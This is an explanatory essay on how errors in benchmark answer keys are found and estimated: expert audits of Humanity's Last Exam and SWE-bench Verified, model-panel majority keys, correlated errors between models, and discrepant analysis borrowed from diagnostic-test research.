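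In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using its own literature-search agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. Some of the contradicted answers may still be right, because contributors were allowed to use unpublished research.

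The benchmark's developers then ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions, and put expert disagreement at about 18%. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Because the rule alone can change the result this much, an audit should choose its rule before anyone sees the answers.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted 668 items unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the faulty items, and the in-house experts settled on final versions of 1,143. They left the remaining 689 as uncertain, because the experts disagreed or the question needed knowledge they did not have.

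Many of the 1,143 revised items needed changes only to the worked solution, which does not affect scores, so these are not errors in the key. The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions before and after revision. "Corrected items" are those where the question or the answer changed.

| | All items, original | All items, revised | Corrected items, original | Corrected items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
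| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Dividing a model's gain on all items by its gain on the corrected items gives the share of items that changed, which is about 26% for most of the models. Every model gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points overall, and their ranking stayed the same, much as it did after the FrontierMath revision. The selection filter probably helps explain this. It removed questions on which the models repeated a wrong reference answer, so most of the remaining errors lowered every model's score.

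The weaker models did much better on the corrected items than on the rest. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the corrected items and, by the same arithmetic, about 24% on the others. The filter would produce this difference, because it let easy questions through only if their original answers were wrong. But the in-house experts saw the models' answers before deciding, and a revised key biased towards those answers would produce the same difference. To separate the two explanations, new experts who had not seen the models' answers would have to re-audit some of the corrected items.

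### SWE-bench Verified and the platinum benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified came from a large audit. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 coding tasks, with three engineers checking each task, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. In place of an answer key, each task has a set of tests that the submitted code must pass.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name not given in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include.

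OpenAI chose to audit tasks on which a strong model had struggled, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, which is 16.4% of the 500 if the other 362 are all sound. If the faulty tasks rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave only 2.7 points for real improvement. Some models did solve faulty tasks, apparently with knowledge from their training data, so 83.6% isn't a strict limit.

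The true number of faults is probably higher, because the audit skipped tasks that o3 solved reliably, and tests that accept bad code make a task look easy. Three engineers reviewed each task in 2024 and still missed many faults. Some of these faults became noticeable only once models could write correct solutions that the tests rejected.

Errors in a key also make it hard to see the mistakes that strong systems still make. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, removed wrong labels and ambiguous questions from fifteen popular benchmarks and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. On these, the leading models of the time still failed some simple tasks, including elementary-school word problems. With the original labels, it was easy to dismiss the last few percent of errors as noise.

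### When systems rival the experts

An audit works best when the experts are clearly more accurate than the key, and such experts are getting harder to find. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes 50 unpublished physics problems that would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, for an average of less than three dollars per problem. Two experts working independently could need up to about 100 working days between them to audit that key. The 2% error rate is one problem in 50, so a single mistake in the key could account for all of it.

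When nobody can prove an answer right, the usual evidence that experts are reliable is how often they agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this agreement for one of the least checkable tasks, judging proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored model-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each set. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, each labelled with the proposal a researcher preferred.

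Other researchers agreed with those labels an estimated 77% of the time. In most pairs, the two proposals came from different sets, and often no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore combined scores from different people to get this estimate, which adds noise. Agreement was 83% on the 50 of 92 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers are equally accurate and err independently, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77). The key would be wrong on about 13% of pairs. A perfect judge would score about 87%, and the best model in the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. That gap is large enough to show that the model was worse at predicting researchers' preferences. A key this noisy would be little use for comparing two systems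 that both scored in the eighties.

Even the 77% applies only to unusually clear cases. Before discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed with each other just 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68% by keeping only the post-discussion judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. Discussion alone did not help, as agreement afterwards was 49% across all confidence levels. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised agreement further. Filtering like this is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but an audit that drops the items its experts find difficult measures the key's accuracy only on the easier ones.

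### Time limits, AI assistance and anchoring

The discussions in TASTE also show which disagreements more time could resolve. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. Another 6% came from confusing text, and 9% from ignorance of earlier research. A slower reading or a literature search might have resolved many of these. Extra time, however long, might not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes research valuable.

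A time limit does the most harm when experts who run out of time approve the key by default. The audit form should have a separate option for an unfinished check, and the developer should report how often experts used it.

AI assistance can save auditors a lot of time, but it can also bring the circularity back. Suppose the auditors in the running example simply adopted system B's answers. They would disagree with the key on 86 of the 2,000 items and report an error rate of 4.3%, close to the true 5%. But they would have missed 54 of the key's 100 errors and marked 40 correct entries as wrong. If they then changed the key to match B's answers, it would contain B's 100 errors instead of the labelling model's, and B would score 100%.

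Calculators, proof checkers and searches of primary sources carry less of this risk, because the expert can check what they return. Experts who use a language model should record their own answer first, then consult the model and record any change. The developer can then count the verdicts that changed and have another expert recheck a sample of them without the model. The model should not be the one that wrote the answer key or one of the systems under test, although a model from another company may still make the same mistakes.

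The main reason to hide the key from experts is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. But solving each problem without the key is impractical if it takes a day, and checking a worked solution is often much faster. When experts check solutions instead, the developer can plant errors to measure how many they miss. If they catch 16 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about a fifth of the real ones too, so the developer should divide the error rate they report by 0.8. The correction is rough, because a labelling model's own mistakes may be more convincing than planted ones.

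## Taking the majority answer of several models as the key

A developer who cannot afford experts for every item can put each question to several models and use their most common answer as the key. This removes mistakes that only one model makes but keeps those that most of the models share, which a tested system is especially likely to repeat.

### Counting and weighting the votes

If three models are each right on 90% of yes/no items and make their mistakes independently, their majority answer is right on 97.2% of items. With five such models, the figure is 99.1%. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and votes independently.

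A simple majority vote wastes information when the models differ in accuracy. On yes/no items, the weight of a model's vote should be proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's accuracy. This weight is 2.94 at 95% accuracy and 1.39 at 80%, so one 95% model narrowly outvotes two 80% models. The developer needs to know each model's accuracy to set these weights, and measuring it normally takes trusted labels.

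The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each labeller's accuracy without trusted labels. *DAiSEE* (2016), which introduces a dataset of video clips labelled for states such as boredom and confusion, describes the steps. The method first estimates the right answers from the labels, then compares each labeller's labels with those answers to estimate its error rates. It uses the error rates to recompute the answers, then repeats the comparison and recomputation until it meets a stopping rule. Each labeller gets a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, so one that labels too many items unsafe can still be useful.

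Agreement between models can reveal their accuracy because models that err independently seldom make the same mistake. Two such models that are each right with probability p on yes/no items agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree on 82% of items, p is 90%. For three models with different accuracies, the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to calculate each model's accuracy, if each model errs equally often on "yes" and "no" items.

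But two models would also agree on 82% of items if each were right only 10% of the time. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applied the method to language-model judges, chooses between such solutions by how well they agree with majority votes. Two models give only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to determine two unknown accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two language-model classifiers, and used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

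All three methods assume that the models' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, so knowing that one model got an item wrong doesn't help predict whether the others did. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the Dawid–Skene method's error rate is exponentially small under this assumption. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) argue in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that language models often violate the assumption because they share training data, architectures and prompts.

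Suppose three models are each right on 90% of yes/no items. All three are wrong on the same 5% of items, and their other mistakes are independent. Any two of them then agree on 90.5% of items, and the calculation above puts their accuracy at 95% because it counts the shared mistakes as correct answers.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Averaging k independent errors of equal size divides their variance by k. If the errors have a mean correlation of φ, averaging divides the variance only by

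effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9, which together remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators. Adding more models cannot raise the equivalent number of independent evaluators above 1/φ, where φ is the correlation between the models' biases.

The formula describes an average, and a majority vote can behave differently. For example, if three models are each wrong on 20 of 100 yes/no items and every pair is wrong together on 10, φ is 0.375 and the panel is equivalent to 1.7 independent votes. If all three models are wrong on the same 10 items, the majority is wrong on only those 10. If each pair is wrong together on a different 10, the majority is wrong on 30, more than any single model. Unanimous answers are less accurate in the first case, where 10 of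 the 70 are wrong, than in the second, where all 70 are right.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail together. The effective number is therefore a useful warning about a panel, but it isn't enough to calculate the error rate of the panel's key.

### Nine models worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of pairs. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes.

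Kohli simulated models with the same error rates as the real ones, matched separately for each true answer and for three levels of difficulty, but drew their votes independently. The simulated majority was right on about 94% of pairs. The real majority was right on 72.0%, and the best single model on 71.8%. All nine real models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers.

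Kohli repeated the test on SNLI, a second set of sentence pairs; on AlphaNLI, where a model chooses between two hypotheses; and on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | First set (MNLI) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
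| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent majority | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Better aggregation hardly helped, even though the accuracy weights were calculated from the correct labels. The largest gain was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene closed 10.5% of the gap between the simple majority and the simulated majority.

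The 22-point shortfall on the first set probably overstates the problem. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and at least 80% of the annotators chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000. If people split 45 to 40 between two labels, a model that picks the second is not clearly wrong, and models that interpret the sentences the same way will all pick it. The simulation also measured difficulty by human disagreement, so it could not account for pairs that are hard only for models. On RewardBench, where the correct answers are clearer, the shortfall was 6.8 points. But the error correlation there was even higher, at 0.440, and the panel was worth 1.99 effective votes. The evidence for a low number of effective votes is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular loss of accuracy.

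Kohli chose RewardBench over its successor, RewardBench 2, because the newer benchmark takes some of its labels from the consensus of models such as GPT-4o and Claude. Testing models from the same families against those labels would have been circular.

Accounting for correlations between votes can improve accuracy, so Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can make up for them is too strong. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted a statistical model, without using labels, that estimates how strongly each pair of judges' votes is correlated and lets that correlation vary with the true answer. Compared with weighted voting, the model raised the accuracy of six judges from 82% to 90% on judging whether a passage answers a question, from 72% to 79% on detecting toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% on checking summaries.

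Modeling the dependence between judges can work because their pattern of agreement carries information. If judges' votes are more correlated on toxic comments than on harmless ones, a unanimous vote and a vote with one dissenter differ in strength as evidence in a way that a simple count doesn't capture. One method Kohli tried that uses correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. The gains Balasubramanian and colleagues found are a good reason to model the dependence when there are thousands of items to learn from, though they compared their method with voting and not with the best single judge.

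### Where panels do well

Panels look much better on mathematics. In an experiment in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different families each solved every problem once, independently. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, their most common answer was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the most common of 32 answers from a single model. On the 500 problems in MATH-500, the four models agreed on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of the answers they agreed on were right. As with FrontierMath, two wrong answers to such a problem seldom match.

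Liu also found that all four models gave the same wrong answer on six of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Liu set two of the six aside as grading errors, because the models' answer was right but written differently from the reference. In one case the models answered "1, 2, and 4" and the reference was "1, 2, 4". In the other they gave two pH values in a phrase, while the reference listed only the numbers.

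That leaves four shared errors, one of them doubtful. The models gave an enthalpy of 1900 kJ/mol, and the reference answer was 11.44 kJ/g, which Liu describes as the same quantity per gram. Unless the question asked for a figure per gram, this is another grading error. The other three look like real shared mistakes. In one, all four models linked an absorption line to the most familiar source, hydrogen's 21 cm line.

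Six errors in 198 questions understates the risk of trusting unanimous answers, because the four models agreed on only 26 of the GPQA questions. The grader marked 23% of those 26 answers wrong, or 15% without the two that Liu set aside. A developer who uses unanimous answers as the key needs the error rate among those answers, not among all the questions. The count of zero for mathematics conflicts with Liu's own results by benchmark, which put unanimous errors at 0.4% on MATH-500, or two problems. The rate was 4.0% on a harder set of olympiad problems and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, where models choose from up to ten options.

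The GPQA figures are also rough because Liu's grader probably treated many equivalent answers as different, which would make both the panel's accuracy and its agreement rate look too low. The panel's most common answer was right on only 36.9% of the questions, whereas the best model scored 77% on Chen's free-text version of GPQA.

Chen's results show that a multiple-choice format can hide how hard a question is for models. At least one of 52 models answered each of 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions correctly. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions. Some of the 52 models will guess correctly when given options, but one lucky guess does not make the majority answer correct.

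Chen also tried all 455 ways of choosing three models from a pool of 15. On average, the majority answer was 10 points less accurate than the group's best model on a hard benchmark and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix, because weak models outvoted strong ones. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. The models in a panel should therefore be about equally accurate and fail on different items. The best single model may still do better, as Liu acknowledges, but a developer without trusted labels seldom knows which model that is.

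### When a tested system sits on the panel

A panel of the strongest available models often includes some of the systems under test. Each of these then helps write the key it is scored against.

If the key is the majority answer of three independent models that are each right on 90% of yes/no items, each of the three scores 91.0%, while a fourth independent model with the same accuracy scores 87.8%. One of the three disagrees with the key only when the other two both give the opposite answer. This happens when it is right and both others are wrong (0.9 × 0.1² = 0.9% of items) or when it is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.9² = 8.1%). The key is right on 97.2% of items, and the fourth model agrees with it when both are right or both are wrong (0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 87.8%).

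The member therefore appears 3.2 points better than an equally accurate outsider. An outsider would need a true accuracy of about 93.4% to match the member's score. With nine independent members, the advantage would shrink to less than a tenth of a point, because one vote in nine rarely decides the result. But in a real panel, members may also gain from mistakes they share with the others.

The running example shows both effects. Suppose the developer replaces the old key with the majority answer of the labelling model, B and C, and an expert settles any item on which all three differ. B gives the same wrong answer as the labelling model on 54 items, so the new key is wrong on at least those 54, whatever C answers. At best, those are its only errors, and the key's error rate falls from 5% to 2.7%. B's 54 shared errors count as correct, so its measured error rate is 2.3%, while C's is about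 2.9%. The new key therefore still ranks B above C, although B's true error rate is 5% and C's is 2%.

Ideally, the developer should leave all tested systems out of the panel and score them against the same key. If there are too few other models, the developer can build a separate key for each system from the votes of the other panel members. But the most accurate system is then usually scored against the least accurate key, because that key lacks its vote. Separate keys can therefore favour particular models, and Arbuzov points out that such a bias can change the winner of a leaderboard, whereas one that raises every score equally cannot. The developer should also leave close relatives of a tested system off its panel, since they may vote much the same way.

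### Keeping only the unanimous items

The developer can remove some errors by dropping every item on which the panel disagrees. Three models that are each 90% accurate and make errors independently would agree on 73% of yes/no items, and only about one in 700 of those answers would be wrong. Real panels can be far less accurate, as in the case of Kohli's 29 wrong answers among 319.

Removing the items on which the models disagree also removes most of the informative ones. In the favourable version of the running example, the labelling model, B and C all give the same answer on 1,858 of the 2,000 items, and all three are wrong on at most 18 of those, so the key error rate is at most about 1%. But B and C both score 100%, because the developer has removed every item on which either of them differs from the key.

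Systems outside the panel face a milder version of the same problem. The filter leaves mostly easy items, so scores are high and close together, and they no longer estimate the error rate on the full benchmark. In Kohli's first dataset, the filter would remove 681 of the 1,000 pairs. The wrong entries left in the key are ones that every panel member got wrong, so they still favour systems that resemble the panel over much better ones.

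Unanimity is more useful for deciding which items experts should check. They can concentrate on the items on which the models disagreed and check a smaller random sample of the unanimous ones. The developer can then weight the two groups as in the *TamilEOT* estimate.

### Errors that every labeller shares

No analysis of the votes can replace the sample of unanimous items. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for judges that give numerical scores. After removing fixed differences between judges, they treat each score as the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. If an answer's true quality were three points lower and every judge's error three points higher, none of the scores would change.

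For example, three judges might score an answer 7, 8 and 9. Its true quality could be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and +1, or 5, with errors of +2, +3 and +4. The scores and the disagreement between judges are the same in both cases, but every error is 3 points higher in the second. The proof requires such shifts to average zero over the possible answers to a question, so the hidden error can favour some answers over others and change which one wins.

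Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between judges. If each judge's error is a shared part c plus an independent individual part u, then for J judges

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement within a panel depends only on the models' individual errors (u), not on the error they share (c), so a panel that agrees more can be much less accurate. A panel of nine models with Var(c) = 4 and Var(u) = 1 has a disagreement of 0.9, and its average error has a variance of 4.1. If Var(c) is 0 and Var(u) is 4, the disagreement rises to 3.6, but the variance of the average error falls to 0.4.

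If every model answers "B" to a question, the votes look the same whether B is right or all the models have made the same mistake. The Dawid–Skene method strongly favours the first explanation because it assumes that models make mistakes independently, which makes a unanimous mistake very unlikely. The votes on that item cannot show whether this assumption is true.

Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires either further assumptions or an outside measure of quality. Another language model is a doubtful choice for that measure because its mistakes would look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Two outside measures can solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. They consider this independence most credible when the two measures work differently, as an exact checking program and a separate judge do.

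## Reviewing only the items where system and key disagree

An error that every labeller shares can be found only by checking items on which they all agree. But developers often review only the items on which a system's answer differs from the key, asking an expert to decide which is right. If the key is wrong, the developer corrects it. If the system is wrong, its answer remains marked wrong.

Reviewing only the disagreements puts expert time where the key is most likely to be wrong. In the running example, System C disagrees with the key on 102 of the 2,000 items, and an expert who reviews those 102 will find 82 of the key's 100 errors. C is right on 80 of those 82 items, and on the other two C and the key are wrong in different ways. A random audit of 102 items would find about five errors.

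### What the review cannot find

A shared error never reaches the expert, because the system and the key agree on it. Even if the experts never make a mistake, the review gives only

corrected error = e_S − e_K × t × m,

which is the true error rate minus the shared errors. The result is never too high, and it is too low for any system that repeats even one of the key's mistakes.

| | A | B | C |
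|---|---|---|---|
| Items to review | 148 | 86 | 102 |
| Key errors found | 28 | 46 | 82 |
| Error rate before review | 7.4% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| Error rate after review | 6.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| True error rate | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |

The review ranks the three systems correctly, but all three corrected error rates are too low, and B's is less than half its true value. For A and B, the corrected rate is further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Before the review, the correct answers that the key marked wrong partly offset the shared errors, and the review removes that offset. The corrected rate is less accurate than the uncorrected one whenever t is above 1/(1 + 2m), which is 0.36 here.

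Reviewing only disagreements can also rank systems in the wrong order. A system with 60 true errors, none of them shared with the key, would have a corrected error rate of 3.0% and rank below B despite making 40 fewer mistakes. A copy of the labelling model would have no disagreements to review and would keep its perfect score. The Omni-MATH-2 review had a similar gap, since the mathematicians saw only answers on which the two graders disagreed.

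### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers argued in the 1990s about this procedure, which they called discrepant analysis. New DNA-amplification tests for *Chlamydia trachomatis* could detect infections that the usual reference test, cell culture, had missed. These detections counted as false positives when measured against culture, just as some correct answers are marked wrong when a system has become more accurate than its answer key. Researchers therefore retested patients who were positive on the new test but negative on culture, and reclassified them as infected if the retest was positive.

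Hadgu objected in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (*Lancet*, 1996) that the resulting estimates are too high, even when a perfect test settles the disagreements. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* also found that the bias usually makes the new test look better than it is.

*Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* concluded that discrepant analysis biases estimates of specificity (the share of uninfected people whom the test clears) only slightly, and generally less than using culture alone does. It expressed much less confidence about estimates of sensitivity (the share of infected people whom the test detects).

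An invented example shows why the two measures behave so differently. Of 10,000 patients, 1,000 are infected. Culture detects 700 of them and has no false positives. The new test detects 900 of the infected patients, including 680 of the 700 that culture found, and flags 90 uninfected patients.

| | Measured against culture | After discrepant analysis | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97.1% | 97.8% | 90.0% |
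| Specificity | 96.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Both tests miss the same 80 infected patients, so nobody retests them. Those 80 are few compared with the 9,000 healthy people, but they are most of the 100 infections that the new test misses. A benchmark's error rate has the same weakness as sensitivity, because a good system makes few mistakes and the hidden ones can be a large part of the total.

The sensitivity estimate also depends heavily on culture having no false positives. If 45 of the 9,000 healthy patients were positive on culture and negative on the new test, the estimate would fall from 97.8% to 93.3%. The usual procedure doesn't retest patients with those results, so those 45 would count as infections the new test had missed.

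In a later reply, *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu disputed the claim about specificity too, and added the more basic objection that a new test should play no part in deciding who has the disease. Under discrepant analysis, the new test's results determine which diagnoses are rechecked. A system under test has the same influence when developers review only the items where it disagrees with the key. The key can change only on those items, and a correct change can never add to the system's errors.

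Later methodological work has mostly agreed with Hadgu. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says discrepant testing is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased, and *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives it as an example of how bias enters a study. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* offers a sensible compromise. It reports an investigation of the disagreements but does not use the findings to recalculate the test's performance.

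### Adding a sample of the agreements

The remedy is to also check some of the agreements. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, credit the idea to Meier and work out the estimates and their margins of error. In their invented example of 3,000 specimens, a new test has a sensitivity of 90% when measured against an imperfect reference. With their figures, settling every disagreement would raise this to 98.6%. Checking 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results, including the two on which the tests agree, gives 95.6%. They calculate that these 800 checks give as precise an estimate as 1,450 checks on randomly chosen specimens.

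The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) offers a similar design for cases where checking everyone is impractical. It warns that the ordinary formulas for sensitivity and specificity give biased results with this design, and the same is true of the ordinary formula for a benchmark's error rate. Suppose an expert reviews all 102 of C's disagreements and a random 300 of its 1,898 agreements. The disagreements contain 22 of C's errors, and the sample should contain about three of the 18 shared errors. That makes 25 errors in 402 items, or 6.2%, which is three times C's true error rate, because the review covers every disagreement but only some of the agreements. Scaling the three sampled errors up to all 1,898 agreements gives about 19, and adding the 22 from the disagreements puts C's estimated error rate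 at about 2%.

An estimate based on three errors is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the number of shared errors runs from about 4 to 55, which corresponds to an error rate for C of 1.3% to 3.8%. The sample also has about a 4.5% chance of containing no shared errors, which would return the estimate to 1.1%. Still, 402 reviews chosen this way give about the same precision as 580 chosen at random. But checking only the disagreements looked attractive because it took just 102 reviews, and this design takes about four times as many.

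### Debt covenants that four models all missed

In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) measured how many errors remain among answers that models agree on. Four open-weight models read selected passages from 15,600 annual reports by US companies and flagged the reports that state a numerical threshold for a debt covenant, a condition in a loan agreement such as a cap on how much the borrower may owe relative to its earnings. All four models agreed on about 89% of the reports, so a review of disagreements would have accepted those answers without checking them.

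Two stronger models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then read a sample of 420 reports in full. They found a threshold in 138 of the 140 reports where all four original models had flagged one, and in 16 of the 220 where all four had found none. After weighting the sample and adding 50 misses already known from another check, Gun estimates that about 5% of the unanimous negatives are wrong, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 9.2%.

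Most reports state no threshold, so that 5% corresponds to a larger share of the reports that do. All four models missed an estimated one in eight of those. The Dawid–Skene method, applied to the same votes, put the probability that a unanimous negative vote was wrong below one in 10,000.

Nearly all of the 16 misses in the sample seem to come from the instructions or the pipeline rather than from misreading. In eight, the prompt hadn't told the models to record that kind of clause as a threshold. In five, the clause was outside the selected passages. Two thresholds were formulas, which a later step in the pipeline did not count as numbers. In the last, all four models found the threshold, but the software rejected their quotations because the sentence ran across a page break. Additional models working under the same rules would probably have missed most of these too.

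A benchmark can have the same problem if the labelling model and the systems under test all see the same shortened document. Experts who check the items where system and key agree should therefore work from the full document.

The 5% also depends on what counts as a threshold. If only plain maintenance tests count (limits the borrower must meet at every testing date), the estimate falls to about 1%. Half of the sampled misses came from a mismatch between Gun's definition and the prompt, so the 5% reflects the whole pipeline more than the models' ability.

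The readers were also language models, which could overlook the same clauses as the original four or count clauses that don't qualify. Gun labelled 40 clauses without seeing the readers' verdicts. Of the 30 with a settled answer, Gun agreed on 24, disagreed on two and left four undecided. In a related test, one of the readers contradicted the unanimous answer of twelve other models on 11 documents. Gun read all 11 and found the reader wrong on seven, the twelve models wrong on two, and the other two unclear. A human therefore also needs to check the cases where a strong model disagrees with a unanimous answer.

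Agreement can also stay almost constant while the answers change. When Gun changed the rule to count thresholds in loan documents attached to the reports, each model's share of flagged reports rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. All four models switched from "no" to "yes" on the same 310 reports, so someone reviewing only disagreements would have seen none of these reports under either rule. The change also cut the measured growth in covenant disclosure since the early 2000s by about two fifths.

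The misses were concentrated in reports with a loan document attached, so a sample of the agreed items could include more of those. The readers found a threshold in 11 of 60 unanimous negatives with a loan document attached, but in only 5 of 120 without one. They found none in 40 reports from which the software had selected no text.

### Letting models choose what the experts review

A developer can also use models' answers to find suspect labels in a benchmark, even before testing a particular system. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported*, did this with 160 examples from each of four datasets that test whether a text is factually consistent with a source. Four models labelled every example using four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the results into one answer. Two of the researchers then independently judged every example where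 that answer differed from the original label, in shuffled order and without seeing either label.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

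On three of the four datasets, the models were wrong more often than the labels they disputed. But when the models' confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83% and PaLM2's from 71% to 81%. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from 76% to 73%. In a ranking of nine models by ROC AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate the two classes, GPT-4 rose from third to first and DeBERTa-v3 fell from second to eighth. However, another small trained model was still more accurate than GPT-4, at 87% compared with 83%.

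The large models are quite likely better than the original labels indicated, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models' joint answer agreed with it, so any mistake common to both still counted as correct. GPT-4 and PaLM2 were also two of the four models used to select the items for review. Because the labels are yes/no, every correction changed a label to the models' joint answer, so the review could only raise that answer's score. The error rates of 6% to 21% are also likely too low, because nobody checked the labels that matched the joint answer.

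The experts were also fallible. They agreed with each other on 75.7% of the items at first and 93.2% after discussion. Many of the items where models' answers differ from the key are hard for people too.

Land and Bikel chose items with item response theory, using the answers of 114 models. The curve for each item is

chance of a match = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance changes with ability. The chance is c for very weak models and d for very strong ones, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. On a sound item, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. They flagged the item if d = 0 fit better, which means that stronger models tend to move away from the key's answer.

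This flagged 874 of 19,164 items, or 4.6%. The share ranged from under 1% on a set of school maths problems to 32% on the hardest chat questions in RM-Bench, a test for reward models. GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as mislabelled, and 81% of all flagged items as either mislabelled or a matter of taste. A much simpler method, which ranks items by how often the ten strongest models disagree with the key, was nearly as accurate on its top 200, at 91.5%.

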